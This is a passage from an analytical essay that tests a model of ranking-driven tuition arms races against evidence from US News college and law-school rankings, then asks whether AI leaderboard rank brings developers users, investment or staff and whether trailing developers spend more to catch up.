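In S2, College B is worse off and everyone else benefits. College A gets first place at little expense because it no longer has to outbuild anyone to keep it, and students at both colleges avoid further tuition increases. College B becomes less selective and probably has to offer more financial aid. The need for extra aid fades as College B gets used to its new admit rate, but nothing in the published equations brings aid back down to its old level.

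Pavlov and Katsamakas say this supports an argument they attribute to Frank, that no college can leave a positional arms race alone without severe consequences. Their simulation better supports the claim that leaving alone has consequences than the claim that they are severe. College B can still fill its 750 places, and it saves money. At 150 square feet per student, each 5% expansion it skips would have cost nearly $1,200 per student a year to run. A president who cared more about tuition than prestige might consider this a good deal.

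The loss might be greater for a real college, which isn't guaranteed a third of all applicants. In a talk called *Higher Education*, Frank says even small movements in the rankings cause sharp changes in the number of applicants. For a college that already struggles to fill its classes, a sharp drop could be far more serious than a higher admit rate. Pavlov and Katsamakas cite an estimate from the credit-rating agency Moody's that financial trouble closes about 11 American colleges and universities a year.

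With three colleges, the one that ignores the ranking could also fall further. The model's rule for dividing applicants works only for two colleges, because with three the shares would add up to 40,000 applications from a pool of 20,000. If we halve each share to correct this, the colleges in first, second and third place get about 8,333, 6,667 and 5,000 applications. If the third-place college had to admit 2,500 students to fill its classes, as in the earlier example, it would accept half of its applicants, and the race might still continue.

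Frank's fullest argument about one college quitting the race by itself concerns college sports. A college that cut its athletic budget alone would risk fielding losing teams year after year. If every college cut its budget by half, the games would be just as close and the benefits would be the same. Frank therefore sees a joint agreement as the solution.

Even a group of colleges can be too small to keep a limit in place. The Ivy League once banned spring football practice to give players more time to study. But its teams kept losing to opponents from the Colonial League, which allowed spring practice. Alumni complained, and the Ivy League dropped the ban.

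In the three-way Tullock contest, the quitter gives up an expected profit of $100, while each of the other two gains $125. Those two could pay the third to leave and still come out ahead, but only if no new competitor takes its place. In another of Frank's examples, 1,000 universities can each start an athletic program for $1 million a year, and the top ten finishers win $10 million each. If all entrants have the same chance, 100 universities enter and break even on average. If one quit, the other 99 could expect to win about $1.01 million each, slightly more than the program costs, so one of the 900 universities that had stayed out would have a reason to join. Total spending would then return to $100 million.

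## Do real colleges behave as the model says?

Real colleges behave only partly as the model says. A higher rank brings them more applicants, though far fewer than in the tuition model, and colleges with a published rank spend more than colleges without one. There is much weaker evidence that a college spends more because a rival has pulled ahead, which is what keeps the race going. Tuition was also outpacing inflation decades before U.S. News published its first ranking in 1983.

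### How many applicants is a higher rank worth?

In the model, moving from second place to first doubles a college's applications and halves its admit rate. Monks and Ehrenberg looked for this effect at 30 private colleges between 1987 and 1997, nearly all of them in the top 25 of their U.S. News lists. When a college rose by one place, its admit rate fell by about 0.4%. *Modeling Change and Variation in U.S. News & World Report College Rankings* (Gnolek, Falciano and Kuncl, 2014) summarizes this and related work, and reports that a university that climbs can expect more applications, higher enrollment and better test scores the next year while giving less financial aid. These effects are in the direction the model predicts, including the savings on aid, but the change in admit rate is much smaller.

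Thirty colleges is a small sample, and a college that climbs may also have improved, so applicants could be responding to the improvement rather than the rank. Later research hasn't found a much larger effect. *Reconciling the Small Effect of Rankings on University Performance*, a review of this research, concludes that a change in rank has a small, short-lived effect, and that moving up one place brings at most about 1% more applicants. At that rate, a college would have to climb about 70 places to double its applications.

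This comparison is a little unfair, because in the model's ranking of two colleges, moving up one place means going from last to first. But a real college that might gain two or three places by building a dormitory can expect a few percent more applicants, which is a much weaker reason to build than colleges in the model have.

The review also argues that these small effects understate what rankings have done to higher education as a whole. It links rankings to the growth of enrollment management, in which colleges employ specialists to shape their incoming classes, and of private admissions consulting. A college could feel it has to pay for such services even if moving up one place in the rankings brings little benefit.

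In a 2011 national survey, nearly a quarter of new full-time students called magazine rankings "very important" in choosing their college. Gnolek and colleagues also cite Griffith and Rask's estimate that 50–55% of students in their sample enrolled at the highest-ranked college that admitted them. Many of those students might have made the same choice without rankings, because high-ranked colleges also tend to be rich and famous.

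Frye and Ryan (2025), in *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings*, looked instead at changes in rank among American law schools. They compared each school's change in rank with the change, a year later, in its new students' grades and admission-test scores relative to other schools. If applicants followed the ranking, the two should have moved together. For rank changes between 2014 and 2021, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.09, which is close to no relationship.

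Frye and Ryan go further than their evidence when they conclude that law schools can safely ignore the ranking. Their own ranking of law schools, based on the credentials of the students who enrolled, broadly resembled the U.S. News list. Applicants may use the list to tell the top schools from the middle ones and still ignore a move from 31st to 29th. The results would also leave out any applicants who reacted faster than the one-year lag.

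Ignoring small changes in rank would be sensible. Gnolek and colleagues examined ten years of U.S. News rankings and found that changes of up to two places are noise for most universities in the top 40, as are changes of up to four places or more for those ranked lower. They also cite Dichev's earlier finding that 70–80% of the changes in rank reversed over the next two editions.

Rudawsky (2026) points out in *Understanding Ranking Volatility* that ties make the noise look worse. If three universities tie for 20th, the next one is 23rd. If it improves just enough to join the tie, it appears to jump three places. Rudawsky warns that universities may respond to such changes, which reflect arithmetic more than performance. If they do, the ranking could set off spending even when no rival has done anything.

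### Does a ranking make colleges spend more?

Publishing a college's individual rank seems to raise its spending. For years U.S. News gave individual ranks only to colleges near the top of its lists and left the rest in unnumbered tiers, so the two groups can be compared. Having an individual rank raised spending by about $4,291 per student at national universities and $3,314 at liberal arts colleges. The difference remained after allowing for colleges' revenue and endowments. Spending on instruction rose the most, but colleges also spent more on student and academic services. In the tuition model, by contrast, the money goes into buildings.

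Public colleges may behave differently because state governments can pay for their extra spending. In *The Power of Attention*, Jin and Whalley reported in 2007 that inclusion in the ranking raised a public college's spending per student by 3.2%. State governments paid for the increase, and inclusion had no effect on tuition. But the National Bureau of Economic Research later removed the working paper at the authors' request, so these findings deserve little weight.

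Neither result shows that colleges are racing each other. A college might spend more after entering the ranking because its trustees now watch the published indicators, without checking what any particular rival has.

Some colleges have spent money to climb the rankings. Baylor University's ten-year plan of 2002 aimed to move it from the second tier of the U.S. News ranking into the top 100. By 2007 Baylor had spent $200 million on related improvements, and in 2012 it ranked 75th. Arizona State University tied a bonus for its president to the university's rank. Gnolek and colleagues mention both cases as evidence of how seriously universities take the ranking. But Baylor was aiming for the top 100, and a university with a fixed target can stop once it gets there, unlike a college that follows the matching rule.

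To estimate what it would cost to overtake higher-ranked universities, Gnolek and colleagues rebuilt the U.S. News ranking formula for 2012 and applied it to the University of Rochester, which ranked in the mid-30s. Their version reproduced every university's published rank to within four places.

If nothing else changed, Rochester would have needed to spend $7,400 more per student, or 10%, to rise by one place. Raising its graduation rate from 84% to 86% would have had the same effect. Spending had so little effect partly because the formula used its logarithm, so each extra dollar counted for less at a university that already spent a lot. In the tuition model, by contrast, a few square feet of extra space per student can be enough to take first place.

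Reaching the top 20 would have been much harder. Rochester would have needed to spend $12,000 more per student and raise average faculty compensation by $10,000, at a combined cost of over $112 million a year. It would also have needed smaller classes, better-qualified students and more donations from alumni. Even then, it would probably have stalled between 25th and 30th unless its reputation among other universities' leaders rose from 3.4 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. Gnolek and colleagues put the chance of that at less than 0.01%, because reputation scores hardly change. The scores of Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Rochester itself all stayed the same for eight years.

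The $112 million is probably an underestimate, because the simulation let other universities' figures fluctuate but didn't let those universities respond. A board that saw such an estimate might well decide not to try, a choice the matching rule doesn't allow for.

Real rankings also move too slowly to fit the model, in which the two colleges keep trading places. According to research that Gnolek and colleagues cite, a university ranked 15th has a 90% chance of staying within four places of that rank. Differences in wealth have persisted too. Chalkbeat's *The most advantaged students attend the best-funded colleges* (2026) reports that elite private colleges often spend well over $50,000 per student on instruction, and that the gap in resources between colleges grew substantially between 1980 and 2010. This looks more like R1 and R2, the loops in which success brings more success, than like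 a trailing college catching up.

Bleemer finds that the gap hasn't widened across universities in the past decade, and attributes this largely to public funding for universities that enroll students with lower test scores. On this account, the balancing came mostly from outside money, whereas in the model it comes from the trailing college itself.

Student demand is a simpler explanation than rivalry for spending on amenities such as dormitories and gyms. Jacob, McCall and Stange, whose work Pavlov and Katsamakas describe, estimated how students trade off academic quality, price and amenities when they choose a college. Lower-achieving students were willing to pay more for amenities, while higher-achieving students cared more about academic quality. Colleges responded to the preferences of the students they were likely to enroll, so some had much more reason to invest in amenities than others.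 A college can therefore build a gym because its applicants want one, whether or not its rivals have built one.

### What happened when colleges withdrew

In the model's S2 scenario, a college ignores the ranking and stops matching its rival's buildings. Reed College, a liberal arts school in Oregon, is the real college that has come closest to doing this. In 1995, after a newspaper reported that many colleges were manipulating their figures, Reed's president told U.S. News that the college would no longer return the magazine's survey.

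U.S. News ranked Reed anyway. According to *Reed and the Rankings Game* (Lydgate, 2018), an account on Reed's own website, the magazine gave the college the lowest possible score in several areas and dropped it to the lowest tier. Lydgate also reports that in 2014 the magazine's director of data research said that when a college didn't respond, the magazine set certain missing statistics one standard deviation below the average.

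Three Reed students tested whether the low rank was deserved. In *A True Lie about Reed College*, they used mostly public data to predict U.S. News scores for liberal arts colleges. Reed ranked 90th in 2019, but their prediction put it 36th. The strangest figure was Reed's rank for financial resources, which was 169th out of 173, although the college spent about $54,600 per student, enough for roughly 30th. Earlham College, which spent about $48,000 per student, ranked 50th.

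The students found no general penalty for withholding data. Berea College also failed to report in 2009, and its score was about what they predicted. But St. John's College rose from 123rd to 56th in 2014 after it sent back its survey, according to *College Rankings Don't Add Up* (Lydgate, 2014). Any penalty for not cooperating may therefore depend on which figures the magazine has to guess.

Reed College seems to have coped well with its low rank. Colin Diver, its president in 2007, wrote that the number of applicants had doubled in five years, the admit rate had halved and new students' academic qualifications had risen. In S2, by contrast, the admit rate roughly doubles. Diver had an interest in making the policy look good, and he gave no figures for similar colleges, where applications may also have been rising. The improvement he described also began several years after Reed withdrew,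 so it doesn't rule out an earlier loss. Even so, a low rank didn't prevent Reed from becoming more selective.

More than 20 years after leaving, Reed was still among the higher-spending liberal arts colleges. This suggests that a college can spend heavily without the incentive of a ranking. Reed's spending doesn't contradict S2, though, in which the college that quits keeps the buildings it already has, and Reed might have spent even more if it had stayed.

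The largest withdrawal from the U.S. News rankings began in late 2022, when the law schools at Yale and Harvard said they would stop taking part and dozens of others followed. Harvard Medical School led a similar withdrawal of medical schools in January 2023, according to The Harvard Crimson. U.S. News said it would continue to rank both groups using public data.

The law schools withheld their data but still responded to the ranking. BestColleges' *U.S. News Releases Law and Medical School Rankings After Delays, Controversy* reports that when U.S. News showed the schools their new ranks in 2023, Yale protested a drop and Berkeley complained about how the magazine counted students in the school's joint law and Ph.D. program. In the model's terms, they had stopped helping the ranking agency but had not necessarily changed how they competed.

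Most of the leading schools kept roughly the same rank. The ranks below come from TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) and, for the latest edition, its *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings and Overall Rankings* (2026).

| Law school | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yale | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
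| Harvard | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Columbia | 8 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Berkeley | 10 | 12 | 13 | 16 |
| Georgetown | 15 | 14 | 14 | 18 |

These schools had two advantages that College B lacks in S2. The American Bar Association publishes much of the data that U.S. News needs, so the magazine had less to guess. Because nearly all the top schools left together, few participating rivals could take their places.

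Less famous schools saw their ranks move more, and many returned. Sixty-two law schools boycotted the 2023–24 edition, but by 2025–26 only 41 did. Among those with a numbered rank in both editions, the 30 that kept boycotting fell by about two places on average, while 20 that had returned rose by about three. That could be a small penalty for staying out, but individual schools moved so much that the difference could easily be chance. Among the schools that boycotted throughout, Gonzaga fell 42 places and Penn State-Dickinson rose 30.

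The boycotting schools' reputations also slipped a little. According to TaxProf Blog, their average score from peers fell by 0.043 points between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, compared with less than 0.01 at the other schools. Neither change is likely to matter much on a five-point scale.

The boycott may have changed the formula more than it changed the schools' ranks. U.S. News dropped spending per student from its law school ranking, along with student debt and employment at graduation. According to ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts*, the magazine had relied on the schools for these figures, which the American Bar Association didn't collect. A law school could no longer gain points just by spending more. In the tuition model, no college can cause such a change, because the index stays the same whatever the colleges do.

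Law schools as a group have had no trouble finding applicants since then. Above the Law's *U.S. News Rankings Lose Prestige, Retain Iron Grip On Legal Academia's Soul* (April 2026) reported that applications were up 11% in a year and 32% in two. This total doesn't separate the boycotters from the rest, so it can't show whether leaving hurt them. Neither ranks nor applications show whether the schools started to spend less, which would matter most for S2.

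### Why else might tuition have risen?

The model's main prediction, rising tuition, has held for decades. According to College Board data that Pavlov and Katsamakas present, published tuition, fees, room and board at private nonprofit colleges rose faster than consumer prices between 1972 and 2020.

Tuition was rising quickly before the rankings existed, so rankings can't have started the growth, though they may have added to it. Pavlov and Katsamakas cite research showing that tuition at selective private universities rose two to three percentage points a year faster than inflation from 1905 to 1965. At 2.5 points a year, the real price more than quadruples in 60 years. Between 1975 and 1990, tuition rose by about 3 to 5% a year after inflation, but U.S. News published no ranking for the first eight of those years.

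Competition could still have started it, because colleges can compete without a published list. Hoxby, whose work Pavlov and Katsamakas also describe, studied how American colleges came to compete nationally after 1940. Standardized admission tests and cheaper travel and phone calls made it easier to attend college in another state. According to Hoxby, the resulting competition raised average quality, tuition and spending per student. This supports the model's broader claim that competition can make college more expensive, but it makes the ranking itself look less important.

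Published prices are an imperfect test. A college that raises its tuition by $1,000 and its average financial aid by the same amount collects no more from its students. Flat prices in more recent years wouldn't refute the model either, because it assumes an applicant pool that never changes. Real colleges facing a shrinking pool might be unable to raise prices however hard they competed. Spending per student would be a better test. If it kept rising while tuition stayed flat, colleges would still be competing through escalating spending, with someone other than students paying for the increase.

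Baumol's cost disease, the pressure to match rising salaries elsewhere, can also raise spending without rankings. It fits the long history better than the tuition model does, and it fits similar cost increases in law, health care and the arts. But it should affect ranked and unranked colleges alike, so it can't easily explain why colleges with a published number increased their spending more.

Howard Bowen's "revenue theory of cost" is closer to the tuition model. Bowen argued that colleges will spend without limit on prestige and excellence and never think they have enough money. Since they are nonprofits, they spend whatever they raise, and costs go up. But in Bowen's theory the available money determines how much colleges spend, whereas in the tuition model the spending comes first.

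The two theories also differ on what a college does once it stops watching its rivals. In the tuition model it stops building, while in Bowen's theory it keeps spending everything it can raise, because its idea of excellence has no upper limit. Reed's high spending fits Bowen's theory at least as well as the tuition model, though one college isn't enough evidence to choose between them.

In 1987, US education secretary William Bennett argued that generous federal student aid encourages colleges to raise tuition, a claim now called the Bennett hypothesis. The evidence is mixed. Singell and Stone found that increases in federal aid were matched by higher tuition at private universities and for out-of-state students at public ones, but not for in-state students. Kelchen found only weak support for the hypothesis among law schools.

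Bennett's explanation is compatible with the tuition model, which assumes that students can always borrow enough to pay. Competition could give colleges a reason to spend, and student aid could let them pass the cost on to students. If so, tighter limits on student borrowing might hold tuition down without reducing colleges' drive to compete. Colleges would then have to fund their spending from reserves or with more debt, and some would run out of money.

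## Does a higher place on an AI leaderboard bring users, money or staff?

Better AI models attract more users, but nobody seems to have shown that a higher place on a leaderboard attracts any beyond those the model's quality would have attracted anyway. Those extra users are the reward to rank. In the tuition model, first place doubles a college's applications, but at real colleges the reward is small. Indirect evidence suggests that a higher rank also brings AI developers few extra users, but its effect on investors and staff is much harder to judge.

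### Telling rank apart from quality

The closest AI figure to the two-to-one split comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where companies that build apps can buy access to hundreds of AI models through a single connection. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked usage there, measured in tokens. During 2025 the largest developer usually had 25–50% of the tokens and the second-largest 15–30%. These shares resemble the tuition model's split, but they are little evidence that leaderboard rank brings users, because the paper ranked developers by usage and the first would have more than the second whatever the leaderboards showed.

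A better test would compare models that are almost tied. On November 22, 2026, the top model on Arena's hard-prompts leaderboard was two points ahead of the second. Under the rating formula, it should win about 50.3% of their matchups, so the two are practically equal. If usage still jumped for whichever model ranked first, the jump would be due to its rank rather than its quality.

Leaderboards offer many near-ties to study. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, and puts between 13 and 29 models in the leading tier, depending on how much uncertainty about each model's rank the calculation allows for. On another large leaderboard, *AI Cartography* (2026) reports that only one of the models in the top 1% stayed there after an adjustment for noise, although about 90% of those in the top 10% kept their place in that group. First place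 is therefore partly luck. This makes rankings less useful to buyers, but it helps researchers because luck can change a model's rank without changing its quality. No published study seems to have used these near-ties to measure what rank is worth.

### Buyers who can switch easily

OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing one line of code, and they switch quickly when a better one appears. The ten most-used models of December 2025 had about 60% of usage that month, about 30% in September and none in February, when none of them had been released. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year. The leader changes here as it does in the tuition model, and much faster than in real college rankings. These changes suggest that R1, the loop in which success brings more success, is too weak here for an early leader to keep widening its lead.

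But customers weren't simply buying the highest-scoring models. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on the Artificial Analysis index, while about 90% of tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less. xAI took the lead with Grok Code Fast 1, which it promoted as fast and cheap.

Customers wanted more capability for some kinds of work than for others. The models they used for programming had an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Usage was also most concentrated in translation, so a model can dominate one kind of work without ranking near the top of a general index. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that Arena's order also changes with the type of request, with especially sharp differences in mathematics and data processing. A customer looking for the best model for a particular job may therefore pay little attention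 to the overall leader.

An earlier study, Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025), reports that customers used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Claude scored lower on a coding test (60.4% without its extended reasoning mode, compared with 72.9%) and cost more ($3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25). The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Gemini had been out for only a few weeks and its free version had usage limits. Still, if a higher score were enough to bring in twice as many customers, Claude should have struggled. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths that tests missed, or that customers may have stayed because of its brand or how well it worked with their coding tools.

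The strongest evidence that greater capability brings in revenue comes from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, by Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026). They followed individual model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A version that started in the top tenth for capability typically lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Rivals' newer versions took about four fifths of the lost share.

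The decline was fastest where customers wanted the most capability. A leading version's share of usage halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but didn't decline in translation. Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of capability on demand remained after they controlled for each developer's brand. But they measured capability, not rank, so their results would look much the same if no customer had ever seen a leaderboard. The same problem affects a finding in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) that models within 150 points of Arena's leader have 70% of the usage that could be matched to ratings.

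Price seems to play little part in whether a developer that falls behind keeps its customers. Zhang and colleagues attribute almost none of the lost share to price competition. *State of AI* (2026) similarly found that a model with a 10% lower price had only about 0.5–0.7% more usage. That comparison understates the effect of price, because better models tend to cost more.

Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open model. Among those companies, a 1% lower price led to about 1.1% more usage. This shows that customers care about price when the product is identical, but not that a discount would win back customers who had left for a better model. If a discount wouldn't win them back, the developer has to improve its own model, which usually costs more.

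OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. It handles only about 2% of the world's AI tokens, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026). About half of its classified usage is programming, and its customers probably switch models more readily than most. If even they mostly buy models well below the top of the index, the reward for ranking first rather than third is probably small. Developers do gain a large reward for having a much better coding model.

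### Do rivals lose users when a new model arrives?

In R2, one college's success makes its rival worse off. Fradkin looked for a similar effect around three model releases in early 2025. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped but usage of competing models didn't visibly change, so Anthropic's new model had mainly drawn customers from its old one. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both quickly became popular without an obvious loss for competitors, so Google seemed to have found new customers.

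Demirer and colleagues later extended this work to more releases and found broadly the same pattern, although usage of Claude 3.7 and a DeepSeek model flattened as Gemini 2.5 Pro's grew. These charts cover only about 20 days before and after a release. Zhang and colleagues followed versions for a year, which may be why they found that rivals took most of the lost share. Customers may need a few months to test a new model and move their work to it.

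Phone apps show even less sign of rivals losing users. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) studied seven AI assistants between May 2023 and December 2025, comparing the 30 days before and after each of 15 major launches. Total daily users rose every time, by 13.7% on average. ChatGPT gained users when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude gained users when OpenAI released o3.

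Some of this growth would have happened anyway. Cohen and colleagues report that the market tripled during the study, growing about 3.5% a month. They also warn that some launches were close enough for their 30-day windows to overlap, so the same new users could count toward more than one launch. A rival whose user count rises may still have lost users to a competitor's launch. If ChatGPT would have grown by 5% in a month but grew by only 3% because of the launch, its user count would still rise. In the abstract of a later version, *Three Winning AI Strategies*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues write that launches reward the developer "without measurably harming rivals," but substantial harm can go unmeasured in a fast-growing market.

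Website visits followed a similar pattern when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, found that visits to Chinese AI sites rose by 460% in two months, and their share of all visits rose from 3% to 13%. Visits to American sites also kept rising, even as their share fell. These figures imply that for every 97 visits to non-Chinese sites before the launch, there were about 112 two months later. By August 2025, American models were back to about 93% of visits.

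Consumers may also switch for reasons unrelated to quality. In February 2026, millions of people moved toward Claude because they objected to OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026). Daniel McCarthy, one of Cohen's coauthors, said OpenAI's active user count stayed roughly flat while Anthropic's rose sharply.

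A higher leaderboard rank probably does little to attract ordinary consumers. In December 2025, ChatGPT had about 79% of daily users on phones, compared with about 12% for Gemini and less than 1% for Claude. Cohen and colleagues attribute these shares to ChatGPT's early start and well-known brand, and to Google's ability to promote Gemini through its other products.

### What a growing pool does to the tuition model

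In the tuition model's fixed pool of 20,000 applicants, one college's gain is always the other's loss. If the same two-to-one rule applied to AI users but the pool tripled, the numbers would look like this:

| | 20,000 users | 60,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 13,333 | 40,000 |
| Second place | 6,667 | 20,000 |
| Reward for being first | 6,667 | 20,000 |

A developer that fell from first to second while the pool tripled would still gain 6,667 users. This weakens R2, because a developer with more users than before can usually pay its staff and raise money. ChatGPT had a smaller drop in share, from 89% to 79%, during the period that Cohen and colleagues studied, while its daily users rose from 122 million to 392 million.

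Developers still have a reason to compete in a growing market, though. In the table, first place is worth three times as much as before, so they might spend more to win it even though losing has become less painful. Growth also makes it less likely that the race will end because a competitor runs out of money.

The revenue figures from Zhang and colleagues show that market growth can offset much of the revenue a model version loses when its share falls. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical leading version's first year. Although its share had collapsed, the median version still on sale a year later earned only 8% less than before, or 39% less under a stricter definition of a leading version. But OpenRouter grew faster than the largest developers. If the market had grown only as fast as those developers' revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67–78%.

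An AI developer can also make better use of extra demand than a college in the tuition model, because it can serve the extra users and charge some of them, while the college has to turn extra applicants away. This could make R1 stronger. But Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries into its next models loses roughly 40–50% of its value a year. That is much slower than the 96% for a single version, but still fast enough that a developer can't rely on last year's success.

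More users can raise a developer's costs before they bring in any money. Cohen and colleagues estimate that over 90% of ChatGPT's users never pay, and every request uses computing power. Anthropic tightened its usage limits in 2026 because demand had outgrown its infrastructure, according to the Smith School. A developer with that shortage needs more chips, so its spending could rise quickly even if developers weren't competing for rank.

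The tuition model's fixed pool therefore describes AI poorly so far, but it may fit better later. Cohen and colleagues expect growth to slow as the remaining non-users become harder to attract. A developer could then gain many users only by taking them from other developers.

### People who ask a colleague first

In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) asked eight computer science researchers how they choose AI models. Seven said they relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and one said peers had recommended 90% of the models they used. Most also tried models themselves. Several waited, sometimes for months, for other people to adopt a new model before they tried it, and by then the model could easily have lost its place on the leaderboard.

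Sadeghi and colleagues say that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still used them as "weak priors," or rough guides that narrow the choice. That seems too strong, because five of the eight knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study and, by the paper's count, only three described using them to narrow their options. The safer conclusion is that the participants who knew leaderboards well used them cautiously, and many of the others didn't use them at all.

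Rank might still matter indirectly. A researcher may ask a colleague which model to use, and the colleague's answer may come from a leaderboard. All three participants who worked on language processing said that reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the best available models, which gives a highly ranked model some users it might not otherwise have. Participants in the other fields felt no such pressure. Interviews with eight people connected with one Canadian university can't show how common any of this is, but nothing in them suggests a large direct effect.

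Demirer and colleagues studied usage data from companies that bought models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In a given month, more than half of the companies used only one model. Most of the rest gave over 90% of their usage to a single model and seemed to be just trying out the others. Other studies describe company buyers differently. Sadeghi and colleagues write that companies often rely on ranking platforms, and Cohen and colleagues write that business buyers often focus on test results and price, but neither study measured this.

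A company that behaves like this doesn't switch models every time the leaderboard changes, but it might still use a leaderboard to pick its first model, and that choice could last for years. A higher rank could therefore bring a developer little business from companies in any one month but more over time. Measuring this effect would require asking companies how they chose their first model.

### Investors and staff

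Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (April 2025) that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores. That assertion may be true, but the available figures aren't enough to settle it.

Borri and colleagues provide the closest evidence, using share prices. They compared companies whose shares tend to rise when AI use grows with the companies least exposed to AI in this way. Over the five days around a release by a leading AI developer, the first group outperformed the second by 1.7%. After standard adjustments for other influences on share prices, the difference was 0.9% and only weakly statistically significant. Releases by other developers had less effect.

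Investors evidently notice important releases. But the companies in the study were not necessarily AI developers, and exposure was highest in retail. The result also doesn't separate the effect of ranking first from the effect of releasing a good model. A direct test would compare how two developers' valuations changed after a near-tie.

Funding rounds are even harder to interpret. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, and by December it had reportedly agreed to terms for another at $350 billion. Claude had less than 1% of AI assistant users on phones at the time, so investors were not paying for a large consumer audience. Revenue is a simpler explanation. Cohen and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue at about $9 billion for 2025, with $26 billion or more expected in 2026. A strong model can improve both a developer's revenue and its rank, so a large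 funding round after a high score doesn't show that the score brought in the money.

Hiring has the same problem. AI researchers may want to work for whoever is in first place, as professors do in R1. But a leading developer can often also offer better pay and more computing power, and either could explain why people join. The interviews by Sadeghi and colleagues are only weak evidence. Seven of their eight participants were doctoral students or postdocs, the kind of people AI developers might hire, and most had barely heard of leaderboards. The language researchers were more familiar with them, so any effect on hiring is probably strongest among the specialists developers most want. But the interviews were about choosing a model, and someone who ignores leaderboards when choosing a chatbot might still care about them when choosing an employer.

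## Do AI developers spend more when they fall behind?

AI developers react when a rival overtakes them, but the easiest reaction to document is moving staff and computing power between projects, which needn't raise total spending. The tuition model's balancing loops, B1 and B2, would operate in AI only if a rival's progress raised a developer's total spending.

### Trailing developers catch up in score

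The best data on catching up come from Raman and colleagues, who followed 422 models from 59 organizations on Arena between March 2024 and September 2026. They used separate scores for eight categories, including coding, math and creative writing. For the 106 times that one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model, they compared the improvement in each category with how far the old model had trailed the best rival in that category.

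Developers improved more where they had been further behind. Each additional 10 points of gap went with 4.8 points more improvement (a slope of 0.48). If a developer trailed by 30 points in coding and 10 in math, its next model should gain 9.6 points more in coding than in math, other things being equal. Luck could explain part of this, because an unluckily low score tends to be followed by a higher one. To estimate the effect of luck, Raman and colleagues split 116,257 Arena votes at random into halves and rated the models on each half. Luck alone produced a slope of about 0.10, far less than 0.48.

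The leaderboard also became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between first and tenth place shrank by 53%, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. Most of OpenRouter's matched usage goes to models within 150 points of the leader, though a model 150 points behind loses about 70% of its matchups with the leader.

All of these figures measure scores, not spending, and Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused the catching up. Scores can converge even if developers don't react to each other. Suppose that every doubling of a developer's total investment adds 100 points. A leader that has invested 400 units is then 200 points ahead of a rival that has invested 100. If each invests another 400, the totals become 800 and 500, and the gap falls to about 68 points.

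An appendix to the study comes closer to testing the matching rule. A gap can be large because a developer's own model is weak or because a rival's is strong, so Raman and colleagues separated the two effects. Developers whose old models were weak in a category improved more there. But when the old model's score was held constant, a rival that was 10 points stronger was associated with a new model about 0.8 points weaker, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. If developers followed anything like the matching rule, a stronger rival should have led to a stronger new model.

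That result is weak evidence against B1 and B2. The calculation measures the rival's strength just before the new model came out, when the developer had probably finished most of the work on it, so any response would show up one or two models later. It also removes whatever all 12 developers had in common in a given quarter, so it would largely miss a race in which they all sped up together.

### OpenAI's code red

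On December 1, 2025, about two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to employees, which The Wall Street Journal obtained. The Journal's fullest account is *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), reprinted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). Several of the events came before Gemini 3, so their order matters.

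| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer and fall 2025 | OpenAI signs deals for up to $1.4 trillion of chips, data centers and other infrastructure |
| August 2025 | Google's Nano Banana image generator goes viral, and the Gemini app later briefly passes ChatGPT in the app store |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares a "code orange" to speed up ChatGPT's growth |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 overtakes OpenAI's models on Arena |
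| December 1, 2025 | Altman declares the code red |
| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |
| Late January 2026 | Planned end of the code red |

OpenAI delayed work on advertising and AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), and Altman wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks. Staff and computing power moved to ChatGPT. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* also mentions daily calls and temporary transfers between teams.

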